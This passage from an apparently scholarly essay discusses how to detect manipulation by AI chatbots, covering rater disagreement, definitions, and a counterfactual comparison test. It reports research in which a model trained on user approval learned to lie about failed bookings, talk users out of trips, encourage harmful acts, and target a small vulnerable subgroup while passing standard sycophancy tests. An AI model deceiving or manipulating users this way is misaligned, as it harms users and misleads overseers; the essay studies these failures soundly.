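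If the developer in the example penalises every flagged output, innocent outputs will receive about three-quarters of the penalties. If many of these contain warm or emotional language, the system may learn to avoid warmth, even with a user who needs comforting. The 20 manipulative outputs that the raters missed receive no penalty, so training favours the kinds of manipulation that people don't notice.

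The example stipulated that exactly 50 outputs were manipulative, but that number depends on how manipulation is defined. Suppose the developer had counted only hidden influence, and that 70 of the other 950 outputs were open guilt trips, 60 of which the raters flagged. If we count guilt trips as manipulation too, the number of manipulative outputs rises to 120, and 60 of the 125 flags change from false positives to correct ones.

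| | Hidden influence only | Hidden influence and open guilt trips |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative outputs | 50 | 120 |
| Correct flags | 30 of 125 (24%) | 90 of 125 (72%) |
| Manipulative outputs caught | 60% | 75% |
| Other outputs wrongly flagged | 10% | 4% |

The same answers can make raters look bad at spotting manipulation or fairly good at it, depending on the definition used to score them, which the raters may never have seen. Any figure for raters' accuracy therefore assumes an answer to the question that their ratings were supposed to settle.

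As with the complaint about subliminal messages in the cinema, we can partly avoid this circularity by telling raters the facts they lacked, such as the system's hidden instructions, and asking them again. This would separate mistakes about the facts from disagreements about what manipulation is, which the agreement figures above don't do.

### Training on users' approval

Some developers would like to train directly on user feedback, such as a thumbs up, which is free and plentiful. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what could happen by repeatedly training a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the approval of simulated users played by other language models.

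In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error. After training, it often said that the booking had succeeded, or tried to discourage the user from taking the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved when it supported them, so it learned to encourage them.

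Not all of this is clearly manipulation in the ordinary sense. Many people would call the therapy chatbot a dangerous flatterer, and the false report about the booking is simply a lie. Talking a customer out of a trip to conceal a failed booking is a much clearer case.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2 per cent of the therapy chatbot's users respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and gave them harmful encouragement, while it treated nearly everyone else appropriately. Such behaviour is hard to find by sampling. If a reviewer read 50 of these conversations at random, there would be more than a one in three chance that none involved a vulnerable user.

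The remedies they tried worked only partly. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to steer users away from booking. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the therapy chatbot's harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

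The users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers designed them to reward bad behaviour. The researchers concede that one setting, in which users asked for advice about trying something harmful, was unrealistic. So we can't use the results to estimate how often such training would produce manipulation in practice. But the 2 per cent result makes the artificial users less of a problem, since a few real people who reward harmful answers might be enough to produce it.

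Approval isn't reliable evidence that no manipulation occurred, because successful manipulation can itself produce approval. Klenk's persuaded users would even sincerely deny that anyone had manipulated them. Paid raters' approval is somewhat more reliable, because the system usually has no information about them individually and can't tailor its tactics to each one. It could still learn tactics that work on most of them.

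### Comparing an answer with a better-motivated one

On Klenk's indifference account, we need to know why a system used a means of influence, and we can't learn that directly from ratings or approval. Asking the system may not help either. Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, and the model nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

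Klenk suggests comparing what a system said with what it would have said if it had aimed to reveal reasons, which may work better. With that aim, the health assistant might have told its user, "That meal has twice the salt your doctor recommended." This gives her a reason to order something else, whereas the shaming message only makes her feel bad.

Researchers already make roughly this kind of comparison. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, they generated simulated conversations in which the model had to persuade someone, and others in which it only had to help someone reach a decision. An early version of the interface in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* showed users examples of how an assistant without a hidden incentive might have answered. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, ratings of how far the assistant pursued a hidden incentive averaged 4.54 out of 5 when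 it had one and 1.42 when it didn't.

In all three cases, the researchers gave the model its aim in an instruction, so they could easily leave it out. A commercial chatbot may have acquired a tendency to please people from its training. If we tell it to reveal reasons, it may go on flattering the user, in which case the two answers will match because both flatter. A better comparison would use a second copy of the model that the developer trained differently. That would be expensive for the developer and usually impossible for an outside auditor.

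The test would also require somebody to say what reasons the user has, perhaps by asking her beforehand what she wants from the assistant. The tester would need many answers under each aim, since a model can answer the same request differently each time, and the answers would have to differ more between aims than they do under the same aim. Finally, we would have to decide which differences matter. An answer that leaves out the price might be a sign of indifference, but a longer answer is not.

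Even a perfect comparison could disagree with Klenk's account. The politician who gives sound arguments for protecting the environment only to win votes might have given exactly the same speech if she had cared about the voters' reasons. On Klenk's account she manipulates them, but the comparison would show no discrepancy. This doesn't refute the proposal, because Klenk offers the discrepancy only as an indicator. In this case, the comparison probably matches ordinary opinion better than the account does.

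The opposite error is also possible. A chatbot may tell a grieving user, "I'm so sorry. Take all the time you need." It might have said something quite different if it had aimed only to reveal reasons, yet few people would call its sympathy manipulative. A developer should therefore look more closely at an answer that shows such a discrepancy, rather than penalise it automatically.

People could still help by reading both answers, without knowing which is which, and saying which gives the user more of what she needs to decide. This is a narrower question than whether an answer is manipulative, and raters might agree about it more often, though researchers would have to test that.

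### Which missing facts matter?

Developers can make progress without knowing whether the ordinary concept of manipulation has necessary and sufficient conditions. A developer who wants to stop a shopping assistant from inventing deadlines, for example, only needs raters who can recognise invented deadlines. Developers also don't need to know whether ordinary speakers think manipulation is always wrong in some respect, because developers can decide for themselves which tactics to forbid.

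The gaps matter more if a developer wants to claim that a system avoids what its users would call manipulation. The most pressing gap is that we don't know how much of the disagreement between raters comes from missing facts. Longer transcripts and information about the system's instructions should help if most of it does. But if raters have different concepts of manipulation, more context won't make them agree, and somebody will have to choose whose labels to use.

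It also matters whether people think manipulation requires intent. A rater may answer no to every question about a chatbot because she believes that software can't manipulate anyone, and researchers would then learn nothing about the chatbot's outputs from her labels. They could check for this by asking her whether the same message would be manipulative if a person had sent it.

Finally, the raters may not use the same criteria as the rest of a system's users. The 17 people who labelled the film dialogues were all students, and 14 of them were women. Wang and colleagues found no notable difference in agreement between the sexes, but we can't infer from students' labels whether pensioners or salespeople would judge the same dialogues to be manipulative. If one group regards guilt trips as manipulation and another regards them as a normal part of family life, averaging their labels would give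 the system a standard that neither group accepts.
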